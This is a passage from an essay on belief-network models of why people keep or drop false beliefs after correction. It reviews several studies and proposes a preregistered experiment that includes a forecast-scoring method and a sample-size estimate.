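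Even the definition of dissonance is unsettled. *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, multiplies the two beliefs, as in Dana's example, instead of taking the gap between them. Suppose a person agrees mildly with two beliefs that support each other. Under the product formula, she has more dissonance than someone who agrees strongly with both, but under the gap formula, neither has any. Both versions also leave out outside pressure, so they have no direct equivalent of b.

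*Structural balance in complex networks* credits recent work of this kind with *out-of-sample* predictions, meaning predictions about data the researchers did not use to build the model. Dalege and van der Does used earlier answers to predict later change, but they estimated the links from all the answers of the same participants, including the later ones. A stricter test would estimate the links from one group's answers and use them to predict change in another group.

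*A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024) comes closer to predicting direction. It uses a language model to place beliefs on a kind of map, and predicts that people choosing between two opposed positions will pick the one nearer to their earlier beliefs. The predictions are more accurate when one position is much nearer than the other. This method could probably predict that Dana opposes the vaccine, but not whether a correction would change her mind.

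Studies using belief-network models have predicted roughly how much people's beliefs will change and which positions they will choose. None of these studies predicted whether a correction would make someone give up a false belief when that person's data had not been used to build the model.

### A test the account could fail

A useful test would be *preregistered*, meaning researchers would publish their forecasts and planned analysis before collecting results. They would estimate the links using data from one group of people who hold a false belief about a vaccine, fix the formula, and then recruit a second group.

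Everyone in the second group would rate the claim, their trust in health authorities and the importance of each belief. They would also report whether they had refused the shot and what their friends thought. They would answer twice, a week apart, so that the researchers could see how much each person's answers drift without a correction. The researchers would then randomly assign people to no correction, a bare retraction or a full explanation. They would tell a random half of each of these three groups that friends would see the conversation.

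The researchers would forecast how likely each participant is to keep believing the claim and what else would change, such as trust in the authorities. Participants would give their final answers in private, immediately and again a month later. Some would earn money for accurate answers, to reveal expressive responding, and everyone would say whether they remembered the correction.

One common way to score the forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person keeps the claim and 0 if they drop it. A forecast that gives Dana an 80% chance of keeping it scores 0.04 if she does and 0.64 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

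The forecast based on psychological cost should be compared with a simpler one that uses only how sure people were at the start, how much they trusted the source and which correction they received. The psychological cost account would fail if adding refusal, importance and whether friends were watching did not improve the forecast's score by a margin set in advance. There would also be reason to doubt it if people whose friends were watching gave up the claim as readily as the others.

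Dalege and van der Does propose a smaller test, in which researchers find the belief that conflicts most with a person's other beliefs and aim a message at it. They expect a larger change than from a message aimed at a belief that fits well with the others. Researchers could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning which belief the message targets.

Such a study would need about 460 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the 0.13 in the survey. That is fewer than half as many people as Dalege and van der Does followed. Comparing several corrections, with and without an audience, would require considerably more.
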